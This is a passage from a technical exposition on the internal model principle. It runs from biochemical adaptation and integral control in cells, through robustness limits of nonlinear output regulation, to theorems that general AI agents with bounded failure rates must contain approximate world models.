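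That argument concerns perfect adaptation, and the bacteria are known to be precise only to within about 10 per cent. However, the time course rules out a memoryless controller such as u = −kx in the room. Aspartate almost stops the tumbling at first, but the tumbling recovers over several minutes while the aspartate level stays constant. Something in the cell must therefore have changed to offset the aspartate, and must stay changed. The methylation level does this, but the data do not show whether it is a perfect integrator or a leaky one.

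### A search through small networks

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, ran something close to a selection experiment. They simulated networks of three enzymes, in which A receives the input, C provides the output and B can play any role. Each of the nine possible links, including those from an enzyme to itself, can be activating, inhibiting or absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. They discarded those in which the input cannot reach the output and tested each of the remaining 16,038 with 10,000 random parameter sets.

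Each of these 160 million circuits received a 20 per cent increase in its input. It passed if the output first changed by more than 20 per cent and then settled within 2 per cent of its original value. Only about 0.01 per cent of the circuits passed. Ma and colleagues called a wiring robust if it passed with more than 10 of its 10,000 parameter sets, and 395 wirings did. All of them contained at least one of two structures:

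- *A negative feedback loop with a buffering node.* The output C changes B, and B acts back on C. In the simplest examples, the enzymes acting on B are close to saturation, so that Ḃ ≈ k(C − C*), where C* is a fixed target. B therefore integrates the error.
- *An incoherent feedforward loop with a proportioner node.* A acts on C directly and also through B, with opposite effects. B settles at a level proportional to A, so the two effects cancel.

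The position of B is more informative than the presence of negative feedback, which 69 per cent of all the wirings contain. Loops in which the output acts directly on the input node, without a buffer, failed, as did all 81 networks with only two nodes.

A short calculation explains why there are two structures. Let b_A be the effect of A on the rate of change of B, and define the other symbols in the same way. For small changes in the input, the final error is proportional to N/J, where

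N = b_A c_B − b_B c_A

and J is a determinant that depends on all the links, including the strength of the feedback. Perfect adaptation requires N = 0. One way to achieve this is for both products to be zero. Since A then has to act on C directly, b_B must be zero, which means that B does not leak. The other way is for the two products to be equal, which the proportioner ensures over a range of inputs.

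With a 2 per cent tolerance, N no longer has to be zero, because a large J also makes the error small. High gain could have produced survivors with other structures, but it did not. This is partly because the rate constants were sampled only from 0.1 to 10, which limited the gain. The previous section showed that a model can be inferred from good performance only if the gain is limited.

Telling whether B integrates the error or merely amplifies it requires the parameters as well as the wiring. In the feedback circuit that Ma and colleagues analyse, the successful parameter sets tended to have small Michaelis constants, so the enzymes acting on B were nearly saturated. If both constants are 0.1, moving B from 0.3 to 0.7 takes a 36 per cent change in the steady output. At 0.01 it takes 3.8 per cent, and at 0.001 it takes 0.4 per cent. Smaller constants therefore bring the circuit closer to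 a perfect integrator, as the approximate theorem requires.

Random search with a tolerance for error therefore found few structures, about 2.5 per cent of the wirings, with two common cores. But the networks were very small, and the input only stepped from one constant level to another. A daily cycle would require an oscillator, which the search did not test for. The cut-off also leaves out wirings that passed with 10 or fewer parameter sets. Ma and colleagues note, however, that an earlier simulation of evolution by François and Siggia seems to have produced the same two classes. That simulation started from random gene networks and selected for both response and precision. Araujo and Liotta (2018) prove in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* that two classes of modules are enough for networks with any number of nodes, but only if adaptation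 is perfect.

### Does a feedforward loop contain a model?

According to Ma and colleagues, the feedforward loop "anticipates" the output by reading the input directly. This resembles the draught sensor in the room, which worked without an internal model but was not robust. A simplified feedforward loop is

Ḃ = aA − bB, Ċ = cA − hBC

For a constant input A, B settles at aA/b and C at C* = bc/(ah), which does not depend on A. Unlike the draught sensor, the loop tolerates inexact parameters. A 5 per cent change in any of the four constants shifts C*, but the new value is still independent of A because B divides the effect of A instead of subtracting from it.

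The loop also contains a hidden integrator. Let z = (c/a)B − C. Then

ż = hB(C − C*)

so z accumulates the error, with a weight that depends on B. Since B = (a/c)(z + C), the equation for z involves only z and the output. When the error is zero, z stays constant at a value that records A. The loop therefore meets the definition of an internal model for constant signals. Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023), in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, likewise apply the internal model principle to both feedback and feedforward networks, "after possibly a change of coordinates".

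The two structures still behave differently if an experimenter holds C at its target by other means and then changes the input. B does not change in the feedback loop, because only the error can change it. In the feedforward loop, B does not depend on C, so it follows the new input. The variable z then no longer integrates anything, so the model exists only while the system is intact.

The structures also respond differently to disturbances other than the input signal. If another source adds C at a rate v, the feedforward loop settles at C* + v/(hB), while the feedback loop returns to its target. The feedforward loop has an internal model of the signal it measures, but it does not correct other disturbances. Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case of a natural system adapting well with a feedforward loop, although it outperformed feedback in their simulations. They suggest cooperative binding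 may be one reason, since it helps enzymes saturate but disrupts the proportional response that the feedforward loop needs.

### Robustness to as many disturbances as possible

Temperature, stress and competition for resources can change many reaction rates at once. *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks* (Gupta and Khammash, 2022) therefore studies networks in which the target level of one output depends on as few reaction rates as possible. *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022) summarises their result as showing that perfect adaptation implies integral action if the target depends on only two rates. The buffering loop can meet this condition because its C* is a ratio of two rates, but the feedforward loop above does not because its C* depends on four constants.

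The result also covers random fluctuations in the number of molecules. Without them, a single molecular species can be enough to implement the integrator. With them, the network must contain an *antithetic pair*, two species that eliminate each other:

ż₁ = m − ηz₁z₂, ż₂ = θy − ηz₁z₂

Here y is the output, the cell makes the first species at a constant rate m, and the output drives production of the second. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference z₁ − z₂ changes at rate m − θy, so this difference is the integrator and y settles at m/θ. *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation* (Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues, 2019) reports an integral controller built in living cells. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes a controller of this type in which the two species are the proteins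 SigW and RsiW, which bind and disable each other.

### Integrators in growing cells

Dilution makes this integrator leak too. If both species dilute at rate γ, the output settles at

y = m/θ − γ(z₁ − z₂)/θ

Suppose the cells double every half hour, so γ is about 1.4 per hour. Let the target be 10 units, with m = 10 and θ = 1 per hour, and suppose that offsetting a disturbance requires a difference of 5 units between the two species. The output then settles at about 3. Making both m and θ a hundred times larger leaves the target unchanged, but the output settles at 9.93. Increasing m and θ together in this way is the quasi-integral control of the previous section. Qian and Del Vecchio, in *Realizing ‘integral control’ in living cells*, prove that it works if all the controller's reactions are fast enough.

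Speeding up the reactions is a form of high gain and can have the same drawback. *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design* simulates an antithetic controller in a growing bacterium and finds fairly low but nonzero errors. Raising the gain of the controller's amplifier reduces them further. Making the two controller species faster can also reduce the errors, but it sometimes makes the loop unstable.

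Natural regulation has the same problem. *Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* models cells that produce antioxidants in response to hydrogen peroxide. If growth did not dilute the antioxidants, the peroxide concentration inside the cell would return to exactly zero. With slow dilution, it settles at a level proportional to both the dilution rate and the concentration outside.

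The acceptable amount of leakage depends on what the regulated quantity is used for. *Autonomous Receptor Tuning via Integral Feedback for Adaptive Molecular Communication Receivers* (2026) analyses a proposed receiver that decodes messages from chemical concentrations and uses an antithetic pair to tune how tightly its receptors bind. The leak rates below are relative to the turnover of the molecule the pair controls.

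| Relative leak rate | Decoding errors, compared with no leak |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 times |
| 0.01 | 2.85 times |
| 0.1 | 4,800 times |

At the highest leak rate, the binding strength is off by only a factor of 1.4, but the receiver is practically useless. The design therefore needs controller molecules that turn over about a hundred times more slowly than the molecule they control.

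## Nonlinear systems in which exact regulation is fragile

Integrators in growing cells are inexact because they leak, not because the cell's chemistry is nonlinear. A constant passed through any function, even an unknown one, is another constant, which an integrator without a leak can cancel. Bin and colleagues note that integral action therefore stays exact under small nonlinear changes to the plant, as long as the controlled system keeps a stable equilibrium. For signals that keep varying, exact regulation survives small changes in linear systems and a few other special cases, but not in general.

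### How one sine wave turns into many

Bin and colleagues start from the plant

ẋ = q(w) + α(x) + u

The exosystem is a single oscillator with state w = (w₁, w₂). Here α describes the plant's own dynamics, and the function q determines how the exosystem disturbs the plant. The original room is the case where α = 0 and q(w) = w₁.

If q is linear, the disturbance is a sine wave at the exosystem's frequency. Changing the coefficients of q changes only the size and timing of this wave, and a controller with one oscillator copes with both. A nonlinear q also produces harmonics. Suppose that the wind outside the room varies as w₁ = sin t. A draught that depends slightly on w₁² contains the frequency 2, because sin² t = (1 − cos 2t)/2, and one that depends on w₁³ contains the frequency 3. A small extra term 0.1|w₁|, perhaps from a loose window that lets in air whichever way the wind blows, contains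 infinitely many frequencies:

|sin t| = 2/π − (4/π)(cos 2t/3 + cos 4t/15 + cos 6t/35 + …)

Each oscillator in the controller removes the error at one frequency. Suppose the room's controller has a proportional term, an integrator and an oscillator at frequency 1, each with gain 10. The error from sin t alone dies out, but with the extra term, a ripple of less than 0.005 degrees remains. A second oscillator, at frequency 2, reduces the ripple to less than 0.002 degrees, but no finite number of oscillators eliminates it.

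The plant can create harmonics too, as in the earlier example with x³. Bin and Marconi (2020) point out in *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* that knowing the exosystem is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the nonlinear problem in general.

### Exact for one plant but not for its neighbours

A nonlinear controller can run one oscillator and pass its output through a function that adds all the harmonics at once, instead of running a separate oscillator for each harmonic. Marconi and Praly's ideal controller works this way. Its function γ computes the required input from the state of a filter, which has six variables for the room. For minimum-phase plants of relative degree one, such an exact regulator always exists if the plant's equations are known exactly.

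However, γ fits only one q. Bin and colleagues ask whether some other controller could stay exact when q changes slightly. In the linear theory, a small change alters the coefficients slightly and leaves the equations linear. Here, the changed function can have any form, as long as its values stay within ε of the original's throughout a bounded region of states. The exosystem stays the same.

Their answer is that for some plants, no controller with finitely many state variables and continuously differentiable equations stays exact under all sufficiently small changes of this kind. The plant in their proof is simply the room with a sine wave disturbance:

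ẋ = w₁ + q(w) + u, with w = (sin t, cos t) and |q(w)| ≤ ε

Suppose a controller with m state variables is exact for every such q, where ε can be arbitrarily small. A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. As in the steady-state proof, the controller has to generate u = −sin t − q(sin t, cos t) by itself while the error is zero. The controller's equations are the same for every q. Only the m values of its state at the start of this motion can determine which signal it produces.
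2. A small q can add any sufficiently small combination of a constant and the first N harmonics. For example, sin 2t = 2 sin t cos t = 2w₁w₂, and every further harmonic is likewise a polynomial in w₁ and w₂. If its coefficients are small enough, the polynomial never exceeds ε.
3. Such a combination has 2N + 1 independent coefficients, one for the constant and two for each harmonic. The controller's m starting values must be able to produce all of them through a smooth map. A smooth map from m numbers cannot fill a region with more than m dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square, so m must be at least 2N + 1. But N can be any number, and N = m already gives a contradiction.

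The proof also implies that exactness fails for nearly every q of this kind, because once 2N + 1 exceeds m, the signals the controller can generate have zero volume among those it may need. Exactness still fails even if the changes must be small in slope as well as in value, since the polynomials in step 2 also have small slopes when their coefficients are small enough.

Limiting the form of q does help. If q is a polynomial of degree at most N, an integrator and N oscillators make the room's error vanish. Together they have 2N + 1 state variables, the minimum the proof allows. Bin and colleagues list polynomials of fixed degree, along with linear plants and constant signals, among the cases where exact regulation is robust.

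Letting the controller learn q while it runs does not avoid the problem, because its adjustable parameters are also state variables, and the theorem covers them if they change smoothly. The funnel controller whose error limit shrinks to zero avoids it, but only because its gain grows without bound, so its equations are undefined in the limit. Bin and colleagues leave open whether exact regulation is possible with controllers that switch abruptly or with controllers that have infinitely many state variables, such as a repetitive controller that stores a whole cycle of a continuous signal. They add that building either kind may require approximations that destroy exactness.

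They conclude that for uncertain nonlinear plants, approximate regulation is the right goal if robustness matters. The premise of the internal model principle, robust exact regulation, can therefore be impossible to satisfy. The loss in performance may still be tiny, as with the ripple of 0.005 degrees.

### More oscillators, less error

Part of the linear result survives nonlinear changes. Suppose the controlled system settles into a motion with period T. Over one period, an integrator's state changes by the integral of the error. Since the state must return to its starting value, the error averages zero. Similarly, an error component at an oscillator's own frequency would make the oscillator's amplitude keep growing, which cannot happen in a periodic motion. A controller with an integrator and N oscillators at the first N multiples of the frequency 1/T therefore removes the constant part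 and the first N harmonics from the error. This argument does not use the plant's equations, so it holds after any change that leaves the motion periodic with period T.

Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) build a controller of this kind for a wide class of nonlinear plants in *Harmonic internal models for structurally robust periodic output regulation*. They call the usual goal of zero error "fragile" and aim to remove only the chosen harmonics. The designer must know the period and have a feedback law that stabilises the undisturbed plant, and the plant must be able to respond at each oscillator's frequency. Their theorem then covers small disturbances and real plants whose equations are close to the nominal ones in both values and slopes. Adding oscillators might shrink the largest disturbance the theorem allows, because it can reduce the stability margin.

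For minimum-phase plants it does not shrink, as *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* proves. The paper assumes a known period, locally exponentially stable zero dynamics, and equations that are twice differentiable and stay within known bounds. If the feedback gain exceeds a threshold that does not depend on N, and the system starts within a certain region that does not depend on N either, the system settles into a periodic motion with

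∫₀ᵀ e² dt ≤ c/(N + 1)²

where c is also independent of N. The rate is easy to understand. Only harmonics above N remain in the error, and differentiating the nth harmonic multiplies it by 2πn/T. The derivative of the error is therefore at least 2π(N + 1)/T times as large as the error itself, when both are measured by their squares over a period. If the derivative stays bounded, the error has to shrink in proportion to 1/(N + 1). The difficult part is to find a bound that holds for every N, since each additional oscillator changes the system.

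The paper tests the method on a nonlinear plant with three state variables and equations deliberately "ugly" enough that standard exact designs do not apply explicitly. The table gives the peak long-run error for some of the controllers, with and without rapid measurement noise.

| Controller | Peak error | Peak error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Gain 40 | 0.118 | 0.674 |
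| Gain 2, integrator | 0.307 | 0.392 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 1 oscillator | 0.092 | 0.245 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 3 oscillators | 0.005 | 0.168 |
| The same, frequencies 1% too low | 0.084 | 0.229 |
| The same, frequencies 5% too low | 0.204 | 0.388 |

Raising the gain from 2 to 40 reduces the error about tenfold without noise, but barely halves it with noise. Three oscillators at the lower gain reduce the error far more than this increase in gain does. Adding a fourth reduces the noise-free error to 0.00000003, because the disturbance in this example lies almost entirely in the first four harmonics. In general, the error declines more gradually as oscillators are added.

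A larger model helps only if it is accurate. When the frequencies are 1 per cent too low, adding the second oscillator reduces the error from 0.115 to 0.084, and adding the third has no further effect. When they are 5 per cent too low, even the second does not help. The stability result does not require the right period, so an inaccurate model leaves a larger error but does not make the system unstable.

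### Learning the model

Choosing oscillators in advance works only for periodic signals. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* instead estimates the unknown function γ from data. In one example, a nonlinear oscillator has to follow a triangular wave of unknown frequency, a case where no known analytic method yields γ.

The controller records the filter's state η and its own output u at intervals, and fits a function that predicts u from η. The designer chooses the set of candidate functions, which can range from weighted sums of a few known terms to neural networks. At first the data are slightly wrong, because η and u have their ideal values only when the regulation error is zero. The learning method must therefore be stable, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the fitted parameters.

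Let ε* be the *prediction error* of the best candidate, the difference between the input required for zero regulation error and the input that this candidate predicts from the ideal data. The paper proves that the long-run regulation error is at most a constant times the long-run size of ε*. If the set of candidates contains the true γ, ε* can be zero and regulation is exact. Finitely many parameters cannot cover every function, so an arbitrary small change in the plant usually leaves some prediction error.

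Bin and Marconi (2020), in *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation*, use a different design that makes the link between the two errors easier to see. For a single regulated variable, their internal model is a chain of m variables, the last of which obeys

η̇ₘ = ψ(η, θ) + h gᵐ e

where ψ is the learned model, θ its parameters, g an adjustable gain and h a constant. Rearranging gives

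e = (η̇ₘ − ψ(η, θ))/(h gᵐ)

The numerator is the amount by which the model mispredicts the next change in its own state. The regulation error, multiplied by h gᵐ, supplies this missing part. Bin and Marconi prove that, for high enough gains, the long-run error is at most a constant times ε*/gᵐ, where ε* is now the prediction error of the best available ψ. With m = 3, doubling g reduces this bound eightfold, as does making the model's predictions eight times more accurate. However, raising g may require raising the controller's other gains too, which makes it less attractive when measurements are noisy.

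The theorem applies only to plants that high-gain feedback can stabilise, and the designer must know roughly what class of signals to expect. Bin and Marconi think that even where an exact model exists, it may be too complex to be worthwhile, and a smaller approximate one may be preferable.

Learning can also introduce its own error. Both papers fit the parameters by least squares and can add a small penalty on large parameter values, which keeps the calculation well behaved when the data vary too little to determine every parameter. The penalty shifts the estimate slightly from the true parameters, so a small error can remain even if the true model is among the candidates. The designer can make this shift as small as desired. Removing the penalty makes exact regulation possible again, but only if the signals vary enough to determine the parameters.

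### Does a smaller error require a better model?

These bounds all show that the error is small if the model is large or accurate enough, but a small error does not imply a good model. The same theorems provide counterexamples. In *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, a high enough observer gain makes the error as small as desired, no matter how wrong the learned model is. In the design with oscillators, the peak error is at most a constant divided by the feedback gain, regardless of the number of oscillators or their frequencies.

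The impossibility proof gives a minimum model size of 2N + 1 variables for N harmonics, but only when the error must be exactly zero. If some error is tolerated, step 1 fails because the controller can use the remaining error as an input. Step 3 would also fail, even for a controller that ran without input. A few state variables can in principle come close to every signal in a family with many more dimensions, if the controller's output depends on them intricately enough, just as a long enough thread can pass within a millimetre of every point in a room. A minimum size for a given tolerance would therefore require a limit on this intricacy as well as on the gain.

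When the gain is limited, whether a component is worth modelling depends on its size. In the room with a three-minute delay, proportional feedback alone cannot bring the error below about 0.03 degrees. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the draught is sin t + 0.1|sin t|. A proportional gain of 10, with the integrator and the single oscillator used earlier, keeps the error to about 0.005 despite the delay. The controller needs no oscillators for the infinitely many higher harmonics, because the largest has an amplitude of only 0.04 and ordinary feedback reduces it enough.

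## Agents with a bounded worst-case failure rate

A thermostat has one task and receives its error at every moment, so feedback can largely replace a model. Research on capable AI agents more often concerns the ability to pursue many different goals in the same environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about such agents that allows their success rate to fall short of the best possible one by up to a fraction δ. As long as δ is below 1, one can still infer from the agent's choices how the environment responds to its actions, to within an error that the theorem states.

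### Environment, goals and failure rate

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, which depends only on the present state and action. For example, when a delivery robot at a lift (state s) presses the call button (action a), the lift doors are open at the next time step (state s′) with probability P. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the robot can always come back and try again. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the true state and never chooses at random.

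A goal is a sequence of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies states to reach or actions to take, and whether this must happen now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the *goal depth* n. "Press the button now, have the doors open at the next step, and eventually reach the third floor" has depth 3. If a goal allows alternative sequences, its depth is the length of the longest one.

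An agent has *failure rate* δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

Pr(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · Pr(best possible agent succeeds)

The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent achieves a goal 2 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 1.8 per cent of the time. The agent's worst result on any goal sets δ, so always failing at a single achievable goal raises δ to 1. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works inside. A *world model* here is an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with a bounded error, so it describes what actions lead to, not just the present state.

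### A choice between two bets

The proof uses goals that amount to bets on P. The robot gets N tries at calling the lift. In each try it must eventually be at the lift and press the button, and the doors then either open at the next step (a success) or do not. The goal offers two alternatives:

- take action a immediately, and then have at most k successes in the N tries;
- take some other action b immediately, and then have more than k successes.

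The opening action only commits the robot to one of the bets. Each of the N tries takes two sub-goals, so the whole goal has depth n = 2N + 1.

The goal has no deadline, so the best possible agent always gets back to the lift for its next try. The number of successes X then follows a binomial distribution, and an agent can win the two bets with probability at most Pr(X ≤ k) and Pr(X > k) respectively. A perfect agent picks the more likely bet, which is "more than k" for small k and "at most k" for large k. The choice switches at the median of X, which is within one success of the mean, NP. If a perfect agent with 50 tries switches at k = 25, P must be close to a half.

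An agent with failure rate δ may pick the less likely bet, but only if that bet is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Even δ = 0.9 permits a wrong choice only when the worse bet has at least a tenth of the better one's probability. Let k* be the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k". Its choices at k* and at k* − 1 imply that

Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and Pr(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

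For δ = 0, the right-hand sides are 1/2 and k* is a median. A larger δ lets k* move away from the median, but not far into the tails of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, then gives

|k* − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ))

Taking P̂ = k*/N as the estimate and replacing N by (n − 1)/2 yields the theorem:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

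Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives estimates of all the transition probabilities. The agent does not have to be competent at every goal of depth n, because the proof uses only about N bets for each transition.

This argument has no counterpart to high gain. The controller u = −kx can start with no information about the disturbance because it keeps getting that information from the error. The robot, however, must choose its bet before its first try, so its choice can depend only on what is already in its policy. Tolerating some error therefore weakens the conclusion gradually but provides no way to avoid it.

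### What a given tolerance implies

The table shows the theorem's bound for P = 0.5. The last column, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, gives all the values of P for which an agent with 50 tries could switch at k = 25.

| Failure rate δ | Bound, n = 101 (50 tries) | Bound, n = 10,001 (5,000 tries) | Values of P that allow a switch at 25 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.0071 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
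| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.485 to 0.515 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Greater depth can make up for a higher tolerance for failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 10,001 yields a smaller error bound than a perfect agent at depth 101. As N grows, the spread of X grows only in proportion to √N, so the two bets are comparably likely for a shrinking share of the possible values of k. Outside that range, even a very unreliable agent has to choose correctly.

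However, a maximum failure rate of 0.9 is much stricter at depth 10,001 than it sounds. Suppose that a goal requires 5,000 steps in a row and that, at each step, the agent's chance of success is 0.05 per cent below the best possible. Its success rate over the whole goal is then only 8 per cent of the best possible, below the 10 per cent that δ = 0.9 requires. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect, deterministic agent that chooses each action from the present state and the goal alone can keep any fixed δ below 1 at every depth. An agent with a memory could keep such a bound, for instance by being slightly imperfect at one goal and perfect at all the others, but few real agents are likely to fail so selectively.

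Whether depth helps also depends on the bets. Lu and colleagues let the agent choose between "exactly k successes" and "exactly k + 1", and for δ below 1/2 they obtain the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.01, this is 0.013, compared with 0.071 from the theorem of Richens and colleagues. But the last term does not contain N, so at δ = 0.1 it stays at 0.031 however many tries the agent gets. Neighbouring counts near the peak of the distribution are almost equally likely, so a 10 per cent tolerance allows wrong choices over a range of k that grows as fast as N.

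Even a perfect agent yields only an approximate model, whereas in control theory zero error forced the controller to contain an exact generator. A perfect agent with 50 tries switches at k = 25 for every P between 0.490 and 0.510, so P cannot be determined more precisely than that from its choices on these bets. Unless an event is impossible or certain, the estimate becomes exact only in the limit of infinite depth.

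### The formula for small failure rates

The last column of the table suggests that the general bound is loose, about seven times too large for a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues also give a sharper result, that for small δ and large n the error scales as

O(δ/√n) + O(1/n)

For small δ, the general bound is weaker than this result. Since 1/√(1 − δ) is about 1 + δ/2, both contain a term proportional to δ/√n, but at δ = 0 the general bound leaves an error of order 1/√n and the sharper result only one of order 1/n. The two are consistent because both are upper limits. The general bound is looser because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of every shape and at δ = 0 shows only that the median lies within one standard deviation of the mean. For a binomial distribution, the median is at most one success away from the mean.

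A separate argument gives the sharper result by approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one and accounting for the inaccuracy this introduces. At P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 5,000 tries, it gives an error of about 0.001 instead of 0.0075. The argument requires NP(1 − P) to be much larger than 1. For an event with P = 0.001, reaching a value of 10 takes about 10,000 tries, or a depth of 20,000.

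### Rare events

For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the general bound is 0.0047, nearly five times P. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or a nonzero failure rate do not need to learn some low-probability transitions, so their world models can be fairly sparse.

A loose upper bound cannot establish this on its own, but it is easy to confirm for the bets in the proof. Even a perfect robot with 50 tries chooses "at most 0 successes" whenever P is below about 0.014, so it makes the same choices for a button that works once in a thousand presses as for one that is disconnected.

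Other goals of the same depth can reveal more, because the failure rate is relative, so the bound is as strict for a goal with a tiny chance of success as for an easy one. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the robot can try for either one successful call of the lift or a run of heads. With P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, it has to choose the lift over eleven heads in a row (probability 0.0005), and nine heads in a row (probability 0.002) over the lift. Anyone who knows the coin is fair can infer from these two choices that P lies between 0.0004 and 0.0022.

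If its environment contains something like a coin, an agent that stays within the allowed failure rate on every goal of depth 101 would therefore need a rough idea of this P. Such comparisons can involve probabilities as small as that of fifty heads in a row, about 10⁻¹⁵. So which events an agent can ignore depends on the range of goals as well as on n and δ.

### Goals for the next step only

The general bound is infinite at n = 1, which could mean that agents with such short goals need no model or that the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about *myopic* goals, which require the agent to be in one of a given set of states at the next step. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy implies no bound on any transition probability, so a failure rate of zero does not require a model in this case.

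For each state and each set of target states, an optimal myopic agent takes an action most likely to lead into the set, so its whole policy is a table of best actions. If every action in an environment has the same effect, the next state depends only on the present one. All actions are then equally good and any table is optimal, so the table is compatible with every value of the transition probability P from 0 to 1.

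Even knowing that actions matter, as they do in most environments, would add little information about how likely each outcome is. If pressing the button is the best way to have the doors open at the next step, the robot presses it, whether pressing works 90 per cent of the time and waiting 10 per cent, or pressing works 3 per cent of the time and waiting 2 per cent. The table ranks the actions but does not show these probabilities. Similarly, high-gain control of the room requires knowing whether the heat pump warms or cools, but not how strongly.

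A model becomes necessary only gradually as the depth increases. At depth 3, the robot gets one try, and a perfect agent's bet shows only whether P is above or below a half. Each additional try adds two sub-goals and divides the range from 0 to 1 more finely.

### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and real environments are seldom fully visible. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For randomised agents, the bound after N tries becomes

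|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, with L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

The goals are the same bets, with depth 2N + 1. The estimate now depends on which bet the agent chooses with the higher probability. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to favour the likelier bet once that bet's chance of success exceeds 56 per cent. For P = 0.5 and 50 tries, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent | Randomised agent |
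|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | None |

The last row matters most. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its bet, and then carries out the tries properly, wins half the time whatever P is. No agent can win with probability above 1, so the coin-tosser has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on every one of these goals, even though its choices contain no information about P. This holds for any number of tries, so greater depth does not help.

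Randomisation limits the claim that depth makes up for tolerance. A deterministic agent with δ = 0.9 reveals P because it has to commit fully to one bet, and if it chooses badly it loses almost every time. If an agent can randomise, these bets reveal nothing about P at failure rates of one half or more. Cifuentes attributes the limit to the two-way choice. Guessing among ten mutually exclusive bets would win only a tenth of the time, so goals with more alternatives might extend the result to higher failure rates.

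Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice for deterministic agents. The original bets are simple to describe, but writing them out as alternatives means listing every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ sequences for 50 tries. The new goals have only two alternatives, r successes in a row or m failures in a row. If a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but one success to four failures in a row, then P is below (1 − P)³ and above (1 − P)⁴, so it lies between 0.276 and 0.318. These goals are no deeper than 9. In general, the error falls as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n, and Cifuentes proves this for imperfect agents too, if δ is below 1/2.

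### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised agents holds unchanged in partially observed environments. This is surprising because the result covers environments where every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is.

The explanation is that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take action a in state s as many times as the goal requires. Moving at random is therefore an optimal way to carry out either bet, and the only informed decision is which bet to choose at the start. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever being able to tell that it has.

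Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if the goals were about observations instead. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can predict all its observations with certainty and be optimal without knowing any transition probability. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, because wandering would no longer be optimal. The unchanged bound thus applies to an unusual kind of competence, in which an agent knows the odds of events it cannot detect.

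In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav derive a model of what the agent will observe next instead of a model of the hidden states. (A POMDP is a partially observed environment with rewards.) They assume that the agent is optimal for a rich enough class of goals and that an experimenter can restart the environment.

Restarts are useful because an agent's expectations depend on everything it has observed so far, so the experimenter has to recreate the same history to probe the same expectations again. A history of 20 observations that could each have gone either way with equal probability recurs only once in about a million restarts. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same *belief state*, the probabilities of the hidden states given its observations. This reduces the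 number of samples needed exponentially and adds only a small, bounded error to the model. The tolerance here applies to the experiment, since the agent is still optimal.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) presents an earlier theorem in which the agent's goal stays fixed and the environment varies. The agent makes a single decision based on observations. Suppose a shopkeeper looks at a barometer each morning and decides whether to put umbrellas in the window. If someone sets the barometer by hand, a well-adapted shopkeeper ignores it. This response depends on the barometer not causing the rain, which weather records alone might not reveal.

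Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which interventions have changed its environment, and they examine its decisions under all mixtures of a large class of these interventions. In almost all environments, if the agent is optimal under every mixture, its decisions determine the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its success. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

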